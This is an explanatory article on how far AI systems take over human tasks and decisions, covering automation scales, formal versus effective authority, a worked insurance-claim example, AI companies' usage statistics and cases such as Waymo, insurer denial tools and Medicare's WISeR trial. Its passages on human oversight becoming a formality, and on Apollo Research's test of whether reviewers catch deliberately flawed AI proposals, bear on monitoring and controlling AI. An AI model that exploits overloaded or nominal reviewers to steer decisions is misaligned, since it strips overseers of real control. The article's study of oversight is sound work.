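# How far AI systems take over human tasks and decisions, and why people and organisations let them

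## What does it mean to hand a task or a decision to an AI system?

Delegating to artificial intelligence means giving an AI system a task to carry out or a decision to make, rather than asking it for help or advice. A hospital delegates when it lets software book, cancel and reorder appointments without a clerk, whereas a doctor who asks a chatbot for a list of possible diagnoses is asking for help. Autopilots and credit-scoring programs took over work from pilots and bank clerks before today's AI existed, and engineers have studied how to divide work between operators and machines since the mid-twentieth century.

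The range of things people can hand over to AI systems grew in the 2020s. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, can attempt almost any task that someone can describe in writing. Developers now build AI agents by giving these models tools for actions such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Economists, engineers, lawyers and AI safety researchers disagree about how far delegation will go and whether it serves the people who delegate. They also use the same words to mean different things.

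### What a system can do, and what people leave to it

Public discussion of AI systems tends not to distinguish between what a system can do, whether people use it, how much they leave to it, and who has authority over the result. Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

Tests measure what AI systems can do. The Remote Labor Index, for instance, uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with one that a paid professional produced. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the "automation rate" is the share of projects in which the evaluators judged the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The name is a little misleading, because a high rate would mean that clients could hand over such projects, without showing whether any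 had done so.

Use refers to who turns to an AI system and how often, and people can use a system heavily while delegating very little to it. In Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguished "fully delegating tasks to a language model" from "batting the ball back and forth". In its usage data, Anthropic classifies use as automation when the AI completes the task with little exchange, and as augmentation when the person and AI work on it together. An AI system has a supporting role when it only informs or assists, while a person does the work or makes the choice.

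How much people leave to the system is harder to measure. In its January 2026 usage report, Anthropic scored the autonomy users gave Claude separately from the complexity of the task and whether Claude succeeded. It was right to separate them, because people may give a weak system a lot of autonomy and supervise a strong one closely. The scores call for some caution because Anthropic sells Claude and produced them by asking Claude itself questions about anonymised transcripts.

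Authority concerns who may decide and whose decision counts. A firm can leave nearly all the labour to an AI system and keep every decision, or let a fairly simple program make the final decision on who gets a loan. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, define the delegation of AI research to AI agents as complete only when the agents have "both the capability and the authority" to run it without people.

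### Doing the work, checking it, authorising it

A manager can hand over three parts of an organisation's work separately. Execution is doing the work, review is checking it, and authorisation is deciding what to do and whether to go ahead. Pistillo and colleagues divide work at AI companies in nearly the same way, but they split authorisation in two. They use "direction-setting" for choosing research questions and experiments, and "authorisation" only for deciding whether to take steps that would be costly or hard to reverse.

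In software, people and AI systems can easily divide the parts of a task. One model writes a change to a program, a second model inspects it, and an engineer clicks the button that adds it to the product. The engineer has handed over execution and review but kept authorisation. However, most of what she knows about the change comes from the second model's report. Pistillo and colleagues conclude from public statements that, within AI companies, execution has moved furthest to AI and decision-making least.

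A second set of terms describes the person's role while the system runs. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, no person takes part.

Many writers use "human in the loop" more loosely than this, for any arrangement in which people take an active part. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three traditions that gave the person different roles. In aviation, the human was there to prevent accidental harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human had to authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, the human supplied labels and corrections from which the system could learn. Users of AI agents now tend to have all three roles at once, usually while trying to get something else done.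 Mitchell and colleagues also warn that the presence of an overseer does not make the oversight reliable, which applies to every position in or on the loop.

The person on the loop also needs time to notice a mistake and stop the system, which goes on acting in the meantime. Pistillo and colleagues treat that interval as a temporary, unintended handover, so a slow supervisor has delegated more than the organisation chart shows.

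### Scales of automation

Engineers have long wanted a finer measure than in, on and out. The best known comes from a 1978 report on undersea vehicles and the manipulator arms that operators steer from a distance, Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. It contains a ladder of ten levels. In the later wording of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, the levels run roughly as follows:

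1. The person does everything, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
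9. The computer acts, and its program determines whether the person hears of it.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 deserves attention because it changes what happens when a person does not respond, whether they are busy, asleep or unsure. The system takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

Parts of a task can be automated to different degrees. A single ladder of levels obscures this, because it suggests that automation is one quantity and that more of it always means less human control. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. That year, Parasuraman and colleagues, including Sheridan, distinguished four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each has its own level, from fully manual to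 fully automatic. A hospital scanner might gather and analyse images with almost no human help, while a radiologist alone chooses the treatment and a surgeon performs it, so neither "highly automated" nor "barely automated" would describe the whole system accurately.

AI companies have recently taken up a newer scale. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in AI research. O\*NET is the US database that describes occupations by their tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 0 people do not use AI, and at 1 it is an occasional convenience. At 2 it assists, while the person mostly drives and reviews everything. At 3 it collaborates, doing large chunks under close direction. At 4 it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request, while the person "supervises,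 course-corrects, and approves outputs". At 5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

Anthropic now applies this scale, under the labels AL0 to AL5, to its own research. The company derives its ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and placed 26% of the work at AL4 in August 2026. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". More seriously, the scale mixes execution with authorisation. A researcher who sends the AI's work back several times and one who approves it unread could both be supervising an AL4 task, although the first has much more control over it.

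### Formal and effective authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Real authority is also called "effective authority".

In one model, a boss and a subordinate, both human, must pick one project out of several. Either of them can put in effort to learn which projects are good. If the boss has learned this, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate has, he proposes the project he likes best and she approves it, because some of the projects she knows nothing about would be disastrous, and his preferences overlap with hers enough that his favourite is better than a blind choice or no project at all. The subordinate has then made the choice, even though nobody deceived the boss and she could have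 refused.

In this model, effective authority depends on information rather than rank. A boss who takes on more subordinates than she can keep up with loses effective authority without formally giving any of it up. Her approval also protects her only as far as a subordinate's aims resemble her own, because she cannot tell when he proposes something that suits him but harms her.

An AI system can take the subordinate's role. It can go through a long file in seconds, which widens the information gap between it and the person approving its proposals, and its recommendations may favour whatever its developer or buyer tuned it for. Pistillo and colleagues cite Aghion and Tirole for the worry that formal human authorisation "may not guarantee a human decision". Approving the system's proposal may still be sensible if the system is more accurate than the person. That is a reason to delegate the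 decision openly, but it doesn't show that a person made it.

### One insurance claim, five arrangements

In an invented case, a pipe bursts in a kitchen and the owner claims £6,000. His policy covers sudden leaks but not slow ones. The plumber mentioned a corroded joint on the invoice, but wrote further down that the joint that failed was a different one, in good condition. The insurer therefore owes the money. A claims handler needs 25 minutes to read a file like this properly, so she can settle sixteen in a seven-hour day.

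| Arrangement | What the handler does | Her position | Level on the ten-step ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summarises the file | Decides and writes the letter | AI in a supporting role | No clear place |
| AI recommends an outcome | Decides and writes the letter | AI in a supporting role | 4 |
| AI decides, subject to sign-off | Approves or rejects each decision | In the loop | 5 |
| AI decides, with spot checks | Reads a sample afterwards | On the loop | About 8 |
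| AI decides alone | Nothing | Out of the loop | 10 |

The summary has no clear place on the ladder because the ladder concerns choices and actions. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, the insurer has automated the analysis of information and left the decision manual. Suppose the summary mentions the corrosion but omits the second note. This shapes what the handler sees first, but she has to justify a refusal in her own words, so she opens the invoice, finds the note and decides to pay the claim.

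Next the system adds the recommendation "Refuse, gradual leak." She now sees its answer before forming her own, and Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree more readily with an AI system's decision when they see it first. She still writes the letter, and she often has to go back to the file to do it. A handler who simply copies recommendations into letters has already lost effective authority, but the arrangement doesn't force her to copy them.

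Then the insurer has the system write the letter too, and asks her only to approve it. Approving is quick, so her manager raises her load to 140 claims a day, which gives her three minutes for each. If she reads eight files in full, she has 100 seconds for each of the other 132. The kitchen claim is probably one of the 132. She sees "corroded joint", which is true, and approves the refusal.

At this step, her judgement stops determining the outcome. She is still a claims handler, her name is on the letter, and the company records every claim as decided by a person. Yet for most of the 132 claims, the result would have changed if the recommendation had been different, but not if someone else had handled the claim.

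Sign-off with the same button could remain a real decision if she had sixteen claims a day, or had to record her own view before seeing the system's. An insurer could check this with a test that Pistillo and colleagues propose for AI companies, by adding deliberately flawed proposals to the queue and counting how many the person overrides. How often approval becomes a formality in practice is an empirical question, and the answer varies with the setting.

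Under spot checks the letters go out at once, and the handler reads one in fifty a week later. There is a 2% chance that she will see the owner's file, and by then he already has his refusal. She has now lost her formal authority over the single claim as well. She can only review decisions afterwards, but this can still do some good, since several bad refusals that mention corrosion would let her ask for a change to the system. Her position resembles the jobs in automated workplaces that the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described, with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

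When the system decides alone, nobody at the insurer looks at the claim unless the owner complains. Managers still choose the system, set the sum above which a claim must go to a person, and can switch the system off. They have formal authority over the rules for handling claims, whereas the handler had it over each claim. But if they know the system's performance only from the monthly report it generates, they cannot properly check what they formally control, just as the handler could not when she had 100 seconds per claim.

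## How much work do people and firms now hand over?

The most detailed records of delegation to AI are the usage logs of the companies that sell it. These logs record what people ask AI products to do and what the products do in response, and Anthropic and OpenAI both publish statistics drawn from them. To protect privacy, a language model sorts the conversations into categories, and researchers see only the totals.

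### Automation and augmentation in chat

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports that began in 2025, assigns each conversation with Claude to one of five patterns. Two count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user gives Claude a task, such as translating a document, and Claude completes it with little exchange. In a feedback loop, Claude does the task and the user responds to the result, for instance by saying that an email should sound more casual. The other three count as augmentation. In these, the user works through a task with Claude over several rounds, asks for feedback on their own work, or asks for an explanation.

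Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that directive conversations rose from 27% of chat use at the turn of 2025 to 39% in August, when automation overtook augmentation for the first time. Three months later the balance had tipped back. In January 2026 Anthropic published the figures for November 2025 and compared them with the earlier ones:

| Chat conversations in | Directive | All automation | All augmentation |
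|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

In the next edition, from March 2026, Anthropic reported that augmentation had risen slightly further in a sample from 5 to 12 February. People came to delegate more in chat over the whole period, but more slowly than the August figure suggested.

These percentages also depend on the classifier. Appel and colleagues sorted the August conversations with a newer Claude model than they had used for the previous edition. When they ran the older model on the same conversations, the automation share was 45% instead of 49%. That difference is as large as the fall in automation between August and November. The rise in directive use appeared with both models and across a wide range of occupations, so it is better established than any single percentage.

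The automated share of conversations also doesn't measure how many tasks people hand over. If the number of conversations doubled while that share fell from 49% to 45%, people would still be handing over about 84% more tasks. Claude's user base grew rapidly over these months, so total delegation may have risen even as the share fell.

In chat, more experienced users delegate less. Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else, and found that the longer-standing users gave Claude fewer directive requests and went back and forth with it more. Anthropic had expected experienced users to automate more. The longer-standing users' conversations were also about five percentage points more likely to succeed, by Claude's own assessment, or about four points when the researchers compared people doing the same tasks with the same model in the same country.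 Part of this gap may arise because people who signed up a year ago, got poor results and gave up are not in the sample.

Similarly, Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with little Claude use per head were more likely to hand over whole tasks, even after adjusting for differences in the tasks they brought.

### Business traffic

Firms that build Claude into their own software use it through an application programming interface (API) rather than a chat window. A program sends the request, and often another program receives the answer, for example to sort incoming emails or fill in customer records. According to Appel and colleagues, 77% of this traffic was automation in August 2025, compared with about half of chat traffic.

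Automation still dominated API traffic in November, and Anthropic found that office and administrative tasks had grown by three percentage points to 13% of that traffic. In the February 2026 sample, Anthropic reported that API automation had "decreased sharply". A change in the mix of traffic seems a better explanation for this than firms taking work back from Claude. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had grown to a large share of the sampled requests, and it splits a coding job into many small calls that the classifier labels separately. A call from the middle of a job may look like collaboration even when the user left the whole job to the agent.

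Other changes in the same sample fit that explanation better than they fit a retreat by firms. Between November and February, the shares of API workflows for sales outreach and for trading each at least doubled. The sales work includes researching potential customers and drafting cold emails to them, and the trading work includes monitoring markets and proposing investments.

### The same task in a chat window and in an agent

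The categories of automation and augmentation are too coarse to show how much Claude decides, because a directive request can leave it a great deal to decide or almost nothing. The original text largely determines a translation, while a request for a website leaves open the layout, the wording and much else. In June 2026 Anthropic therefore published scores for how much Claude decides by itself, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Calculations, translations and short answers to questions scored lowest, and apps, games and presentations were among the highest.

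Claude scored higher on autonomy in Claude Code than in chat for 26 of the 31 types of output. People made similar requests for blog posts and articles in both, but the median chat conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single prompt from a person.

The gap averaged a fairly modest 0.37 points across all conversations, so the blog post is a more striking case than most. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same task, and the rest came from the different mix of tasks in the two products. Anthropic had pooled chat with Cowork, another product in which Claude can work by itself for long periods, and this probably made the gap look smaller.

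Claude Code users also choose Anthropic's most capable models far more often, which might have explained the whole difference. But among conversations with one class of model, Sonnet, Claude Code sessions still scored 0.26 points higher. How much people delegate therefore depends partly on the product they use, as well as on what the model can do. However, the comparison does not control for differences between users. Someone who opens a coding agent to write an article may be more willing to accept a first draft than someone who opens a chat window.

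### Who decides what in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to count decisions directly, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude-based classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning and execution, and credited each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions concern which files to change, what code to write, which language to use and which commands to run.

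In an invented example, an accountant asks Claude for a script to reconcile two ledgers. She decides that the script should match entries by invoice number and list mismatches without correcting them, and that the job is done when the totals agree with the bank statement. Claude decides to add a monthly summary, so she has made three of the four planning decisions, or 75%. Claude then chooses the programming language, the file layout, how to read the dates and which commands to use for testing, while she insists only that it leave the original spreadsheet untouched. She has made one of the five execution decisions, or 20%.

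Her session is close to the average, in which people made about 70% of planning decisions and about 20% of execution decisions. Claude took around ten actions per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command. It took about 16 actions per turn when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user kept more than 80% of the execution decisions.

People who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction. A prompt from a novice typically led to five actions and about 600 words of output, and one from an expert to 12 actions and 3,200 words. This is compatible with the finding that long-standing chat users delegate less, because that study recorded how long people had used Claude, while this one measured how well they understood the task. The accountant could be new to Claude Code and still rank as an expert, because she can state precisely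 which rules the script must follow.

The 70% figure probably overstates the user's role. It gives every decision the same weight, so choosing what to build counts no more than choosing when to stop. It also does not show where the options came from. If Claude had offered the accountant three ways of matching entries and she had picked one, a classifier could reasonably credit her with the decision, although Claude had drawn up the list. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code most often stopped work to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of its stops. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the user has formal authority over that choice, but her effective authority depends on how well she can judge the options.

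The sample also left out sessions in which a user or program launches Claude Code with a single command and no conversation follows. Anthropic says these sessions make up a substantial share of activity. People probably make fewer decisions in them because they are not present while the work goes on.

The kind of work people handed over also changed. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October and April. The share spent deploying, configuring and running software grew from 14% to 21%, and the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. The researchers estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%.

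### Larger tasks and several agents at once

OpenAI's rival product, Codex, began in April 2025 as a coding agent, and people now also use it to draft documents and analyse data. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, estimated how long the tasks people gave it would take an experienced person without AI. They took a random 0.1% of individual account holders who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data, and a language model read a subset of their requests and estimated the time for each.

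The share of these users who sent at least one request worth an hour or more of human work rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. The share who sent at least one worth eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. These figures describe each person's largest request in a month, not a typical one. People who send more requests have more chances to send a large one, so part of the rise may reflect heavier use.

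The estimates also measure the work people asked Codex to do, whether or not it succeeded. A person may hand over a day's work, find the result unusable and redo it by hand. The Remote Labor Index evaluates finished work, but only in tests.

Johnston and colleagues also counted how many Codex agents a person ran at the same time. Two agents counted as parallel if they worked in separate threads and overlapped for more than 30 seconds. Their data, from June 2026, covered OpenAI's own staff, people with accounts through an organisation, and people with personal accounts:

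| Measure | OpenAI staff | Client organisations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of ChatGPT or Codex who used Codex in the past 28 days | Almost all | 17.3% | Under 1% |
| Codex's share of all text generated in the two products | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |
| Codex users who used a saved workflow that week | 96.2% | 30.4% | 25.7% |

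Among OpenAI staff, 28.6% ran five or more agents at once at some point in the week. The median employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on 11 June, while the top 1% had recently averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day by running agents in parallel. By August 2026, hours of interactive agent work at Anthropic outnumbered employees' hours by six to one, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). An hour of agent running time may correspond to much more or much less than an hour of human labour.

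The second row of the table makes Codex look more widespread in client organisations than it is. Only about one user in six had used it, but those users generated most of the text. Heavy users also raise the totals within professions. Among engineers in client organisations, Codex produced 88.3% of all the text, but the average engineer's share was 26.8%. For legal staff, the figures were 17.6% and 1.9%. Studies that count text therefore mostly describe a minority of heavy users.

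OpenAI's staff delegate much more work to AI than its customers do, although the models are broadly the same. Johnston and colleagues attribute the gap to access to the right files, managers' expectations, training, and arrangements for reviewing the results. OpenAI puts no limit on its employees' use. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of generated text rose from close to zero in January 2026 to about 20% by early April, and then to 75% within a month. This coincided with a company-wide drive to adopt Codex, with training sessions and regular feedback.

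A law firm or a council could not necessarily copy that. OpenAI's staff know the models unusually well, and the company has good reason to use its own product heavily. Their work also includes far more software than most. The study's six authors were all OpenAI employees or paid contractors, and they describe the company as an indication of what use might look like where there are few obstacles, not as a typical workplace.

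### How long agents work alone, and the deployment overhang

Another way to measure delegation is to time how long an agent works before a person is involved again. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured turns in Claude Code, which start when Claude begins work and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had barely changed in months, but the longest turns became much longer. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by early January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

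This growth was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. The researchers argue that turns should have lengthened in steps if users were giving each model as much as it could manage. They also cite an estimate by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could complete half of the software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than their users give them.

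The comparison with METR is weaker evidence than it first appears, as Anthropic partly acknowledges. METR's five hours are the time a person would need, while the 45 minutes are the time Claude spent. If Claude does five hours of human work in 40 minutes, the two figures describe the same task. METR also tests models without human interaction or real consequences. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to hand over real work, since the user must check everything to find the failures.

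The mix of users in the sample also affects the results. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, in a period when the number of Claude Code users doubled. New users tend to supervise more closely at first, so a growing user base can hide increases in how much individuals delegate.

Comparisons of similar models in different circumstances give better evidence of an overhang. People left Sonnet more to decide in Claude Code than in chat, and OpenAI's staff handed over far more than its customers did. The models were therefore probably working below their limits in chat and for OpenAI's customers. Those users may have had good reason to be cautious, such as less tolerance for errors or less time to check the work.

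### Beyond software and early adopters

Agents have so far spread unevenly across kinds of work. Anthropic examined almost a million tool calls, the single actions that agents take through its API, and found that nearly half were in software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent. Counting actions rather than jobs exaggerates software's lead, because a coding job can involve hundreds of small file edits while a customer enquiry may need two or three steps, but the gap is too large for this to be the only cause.

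Coding agents often leave traces in the code they help write, so their use can be measured without relying on their sellers' logs. A study of 128,000 public projects on GitHub, a site where many developers store their programs, detected coding agents in an estimated 16–23% of them by the end of October 2025. Anthropic cites this study. A follow-up with the same method found rates more than twice as high among newer projects. These are probably undercounts, since some agents leave no trace. The method also can't distinguish an agent that wrote one line from one that wrote the whole program.

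Across the workforce, using AI is much more common than delegating work to it. In a Gallup survey that Appel and colleagues cite, 40% of US employees said in 2025 that they used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023. That figure counts any use, however slight. Johnston and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Dillon and colleagues (2025) gave workers an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. The workers saved time, especially on email, but the researchers found little evidence that the number or mix of the workers' tasks changed.

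Handing over a task may also help a firm less than the time saved suggests. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that large gains in writing code led to smaller gains in finished software, because people still had to carry out the later steps. If an agent halves the time needed to write a program but the program then waits two weeks for review, the customer may not get it much sooner.

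The people in the companies' data are far from representative of workers. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users in spring 2026 and linked their answers to their usage. About 30% worked in computing and mathematical jobs, which make up 4% of US employment, and only 12% were women. The researchers excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period. Over a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, but they were self-selected and already used Claude regularly.

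Errors in the classification can be hard to find because AI models do the classifying. In the Claude Code study, the researchers compared some labels with automatic records. Where the classifier had labelled a session as creating or changing code, the records showed code changes more than 90% of the time. The researchers could not check the split between 70% and 20% this way, because automatic records cannot show who made a decision. A stronger model agreed with the classifiers on the majority of sessions, but it may have disagreed on many others. Anthropic notes that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to settle the matter either.

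The companies that publish these figures also sell the products. They gain if customers believe that everyone else is delegating successfully and if regulators believe that people remain in charge, so it is hard to say which way any bias would run. Anthropic releases much of the data behind its Economic Index, and says that in 2026 it ran a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of how people use Claude. Outsiders can reanalyse the published totals but cannot read the conversations they are based on.

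Even AI companies see only part of how their systems are used. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of tool calls and that only 0.8% of calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But it sees only the requests that reach Claude, not the systems its customers have built around the model. When Claude orders a financial trade, Anthropic does not know whether the trade goes through. A person may later check the work of an agent that seems to act alone, and Anthropic cannot tell how carefully.

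## Which decisions about people's lives are made without a person?

Usage logs rarely show what happens to the passengers, patients or job applicants affected by a decision. Regulators' data, court filings and public inquiries provide some of this information for a few civilian fields. Of the systems covered here that are running today, only driverless taxis openly make decisions on a large scale without a person approving them. In insurance, medicine and hiring, a person usually signs off on the decision, or the organisation says one does, but critics dispute how much that person decides.

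### Driving

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. The passenger picks the destination, and the software decides when to brake, change lane or pull out across traffic. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to Hubbard's (2026) *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, which uses data from the state's regulator. Its network covered 14 cities at the start of that month, before it opened in Las Vegas, according to Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Opens Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*.

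Waymo also employs remote staff. The company says its cars can request help from them in confusing situations, such as an improvised road closure, and the staff reply with information or suggest a path. The software can reject the suggestion and stays in control of the car. The staff do not approve each manoeuvre and help mainly on request, so they provide little protection if the software misreads a scene without flagging any uncertainty.

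Waymo's safety record is the best measured of any case here, though the company did the measuring. Its figures, reported by Asianet Newsable, cover more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026. They show 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury. I would put more weight on the 82%, because serious crashes are already rare and a 94% cut leaves few to count. Both figures depend on an estimate of how human drivers would have fared. Even if that estimate were double the true figure, Waymo would have had 64% fewer injury crashes.

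Hubbard reports that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. This may make Waymo look safer in the comparison than it is, because an empty car has no occupant to hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least one.

Driverless cars still make mistakes. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Every car runs the same program, so the whole fleet can repeat a mistake until engineers fix it, but the fix then reaches every car.

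### Health insurance

American health insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage, a version of the federal Medicare insurance scheme for older people, made nearly 50 million of these decisions in 2023, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry.

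The insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx to check claims that arrive after treatment. It compares the procedure with the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it and passes mismatches to company doctors, who can reject them in batches. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A pending lawsuit alleges a similar rate of about one denial a second. Cigna replies that PxDx is simple sorting software and that nobody goes without care because of it, since the treatment has already happened. The patient may still get the bill, however. No doctor can read a file in 1.2 seconds, so if the reported timing is right, the software's comparison decided these claims and the doctors only signed the rejections.

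NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, built nH Predict to estimate how many days of care patients will need after leaving hospital, by comparing them with about six million earlier patients. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then denied further coverage, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate's 2023 lawsuit over the tool's forecasts alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed such denials, and that the company reversed about 90% of the denials that were appealed.

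The allegation doesn't support the 90% error rate that people often quote from it. Out of 1,000 denials, two patients would appeal and probably both would win, leaving 998 denials untested. Patients with strong cases may be likelier to appeal, although some are surely too ill or too tired to try. Federal investigators found a similar pattern in records that don't come from the plaintiffs. Medicare Advantage plans eventually approved about 95% of the denied nursing stays that patients appealed, and 97% of those that naviHealth had processed. Across all treatments, patients appealed about 12% of the plans' 3.2 million refusals in 2023, leaving around 2.8 million unchallenged, and won more than 80% of those appeals.

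UnitedHealth says it uses nH Predict to guide care planning, not to make coverage decisions. But HEALTH CARE un-covered cites internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, with staff who missed it risking discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is under five hours. Even if the target applied to averages, case managers had a personal reason to follow the forecast. The case was still pending in late September 2026, as were suits against Cigna and against Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict.

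### Medicare's own trial

The government's traditional Medicare had rarely required approval before treatment. On 1 January 2026 it began a six-year trial called WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six private companies use AI to help review requests for services thought prone to waste, such as steroid injections for back pain. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, says that AI does not make the final decision to deny payment, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. A licensed clinician must review every denial.

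However, the payment scheme rewards companies for requests that do not lead to a paid claim, though they lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Their share can reach 25% of the savings, and CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*. Low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the agency.

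A company that wrongly refused 100 injections worth $1,000 each would earn $25,000 at the full 25% rate. If patients appealed and won as often as they do in Medicare Advantage, about ten refusals would be overturned and the company would keep $22,500. A further 10% cut for quality would still leave it about $20,000. WISeR's real appeal rate may be quite different. Members of Congress asked CMS for it in June 2026, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026).

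The early results are consistent with the actuary's warning but don't prove it. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. In Texas, reviewers approved 62% of requests at first review, compared with a national average of 92% in traditional Medicare, the National Law Review reports. But CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, so a lower approval rate is not surprising. The totals also don't separate the software's part in the refusals from the clinicians' part.

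Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University compared the six states with the rest of the country. According to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), they found that steroid injections fell by 15.0% in the first half of 2026 and the other targeted services by 19.5%. These declines could reflect doctors no longer requesting approval as well as refusals. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

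There was probably some waste to find. Average spending per service on skin substitutes, the costliest item on the list, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to figures from the health policy organisation KFF cited by Financial Express. Some patients also had good claims. Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington state who could not walk because of back pain, was refused after three weeks and approved four weeks later. Between January and March, CMS sent letters to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable denials. Congress may end the trial, since members have proposed a resolution to repeal it, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

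### Prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah allowed the start-up Doctronic to use an AI chatbot to renew prescriptions, under a "regulatory sandbox" that lets officials waive laws for promising technology. A doctor must already have diagnosed the patient and prescribed the drug. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their health, checks for conflicts with other treatment, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. The list covers 192 medicines and excludes opioids, stimulants for ADHD and injections, according to ICT&health's *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor*.

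That Dutch headline, which describes the AI as prescribing independently, overstates how far the pilot had gone by the summer. Doctors must approve the system's first 250 decisions in each drug category before it may proceed without them, and they then check samples. In July, KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that the company expected to move to full automation soon.

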